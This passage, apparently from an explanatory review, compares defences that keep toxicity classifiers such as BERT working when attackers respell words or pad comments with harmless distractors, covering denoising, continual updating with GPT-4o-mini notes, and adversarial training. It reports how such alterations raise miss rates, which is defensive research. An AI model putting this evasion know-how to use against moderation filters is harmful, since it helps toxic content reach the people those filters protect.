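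The defence is a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to predict the original text from a damaged version. The researchers altered 70% of the words in a large collection of text and trained the network to recover each one from its characters and the words around it. The network passes its internal vectors to the classifier, rather than the corrected text a normaliser would pass, so the classifier doesn't have to accept a single guess at the original.

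The table gives the miss rates on toxic Wikipedia comments:

| Model | Unaltered | Altered words | Altered words and distractors | The same, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 8.6% | 39.2% | 39.6% | 23.5% |
| Denoising model | 10.6% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 26.7% |
| Average of both | – | – | 27.5% | 20.1% |

Denoising cut BERT's misses by only 3.4 percentage points when words were altered without adding distractors. This advantage disappeared when distractors were added, because repeated harmless phrases reduced the denoising model's performance more than BERT's. Adversarial training recovered more than denoising, but its training examples contained the same kinds of noise as the test.

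Without adversarial training, much of the large apparent improvement from averaging the two models came from flagging more text. The published scores imply that about 59% of BERT's flags were correct, compared with 50% of the pair's. Averaging gave a real improvement after adversarial training, when the pair missed fewer toxic comments than BERT and about the same share of its flags were correct.

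Kurita and colleagues point out that training the denoising model requires knowing what kinds of letter changes to expect, but not which words an attacker will change. This is an advantage over adversarial training on toxic comments, since an attacker can easily choose a new word.

### Updating a detector as alterations appear

If no training set can cover every future alteration, a developer can keep retraining the classifier. But a network trained on one task after another tends to forget the earlier ones. When Kang and colleagues trained BERT on their nine alterations in sequence, its average accuracy at the end was 78.3%, compared with 85.9% when it was trained on all the data together.

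Their method, ContiGuard, makes three changes. First, GPT-4o-mini writes a short note on what an altered comment may mean and why it may be toxic. The detector converts the comment and the note into vectors, *x* and *a*, and combines them:

*f* = (*x* + *w* × *a*) / (1 + *w*)

A small network computes *w*, a number between 0 and 1, from the difference between the two vectors. At 0 the note has no effect, and at 1 it counts as much as the comment. Two respellings of the same insult may look very different, but their notes should be similar, so the detector can learn from what the notes share.

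Second, the method measures how each part of the combined vector affects the scores for "toxic" and "harmless". A part that pushes both scores in the same direction doesn't help separate them, so training makes such parts neutral and strengthens the others. Third, the developer keeps a few examples of each earlier alteration. The updated detector trains on these again to give them nearly the same vectors as the previous version did.

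ContiGuard scored 86.5% after all nine alterations, averaged over four orders. Kang and colleagues emphasise that it outperformed joint training, in which a detector learns from all the data at once, but it led by only 0.6 points, and by less than 0.05 in two of the four orders. The comparison also favoured ContiGuard, because the jointly trained detector received no notes from GPT-4o-mini. Without those notes, ContiGuard scored 82.0%, almost four points below joint training. The result shows that updating a detector with a language model's help can match retraining it from scratch without that help. A jointly trained detector with the same notes might well outperform both.

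GPT-4o-mini was not a good detector by itself, with an accuracy of 69.5% on the altered comments and 80.1% on *NoisyHate*, the collection of human respellings. ContiGuard was more accurate on both, and on *NoisyHate* it was more accurate even without notes at test time. Without notes, it could process about 220 comments a second. Training on 20% of the data took about nine minutes per alteration. Detectors trained on 20% to 60% of the data did better on *NoisyHate* than those trained on all of it. Kang and colleagues suggest that people alter words more mildly than their program does.

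The method still depends on someone noticing a new alteration and labelling examples of it. In the experiment, the researchers supplied 2,584 training examples of each alteration, already sorted by type. Apart from *NoisyHate*, the data was artificial English text, and they tested only one small detector, BERT-base. They also reported accuracy without separating missed toxic comments from false flags.

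### Comparing the approaches

These studies used different texts and scores, so the table compares the kinds of strengths and costs they found instead of ranking the methods:

| Approach | New alterations | Unaltered text | False flags | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Works on similar ones, often fails on others | Little loss in some tests, large in others | Can rise sharply on altered text | Retraining, but no extra time per message |
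| Byte-level model | Accuracy falls more slowly, but still falls | Close to subword models in Perspective's tests | No separate rates | Longer inputs and expensive pretraining |
| Denoising | Must know the kinds of change, but not the words | Slightly more misses than BERT | No separate rates | An extra network for every message |
| Continual updating | Needs labelled examples of each new kind | About 89% accuracy | No separate rates | Repeated retraining and, optionally, a language model for every message |

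Adversarial training lowers performance on unaltered text by widely varying amounts. The F1 scores of Kurita and colleagues' two models fell by about three points on unaltered Wikipedia comments. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports much larger losses for classifiers trained on Jigsaw's comments, where adding one altered text for every three unaltered ones lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. For those classifiers, switching off two attention heads, small components that combine information from different tokens, worked at least as well on altered text and lowered accuracy on unaltered text by less than one point. For classifiers trained on *ToxiGen*, however, adding altered text to the training data worked far better than switching off heads, raising accuracy on altered text by 45 to 59 points. Because both the loss and the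 better method depend on the classifier, a developer has to measure them on the model in question.

None of the main experiments here reports results for phonetic respelling alone, and the best evidence on it comes from Korean. The test of HiveTraceGuard-Pro is one of the few on romanised text to directly measure both missed harmful requests and false flags. Although the model had trained on 3,566 romanised examples, it wrongly flagged 13.1% of harmless requests when they were in Latin letters, compared with about 5.3% when they were in Cyrillic.
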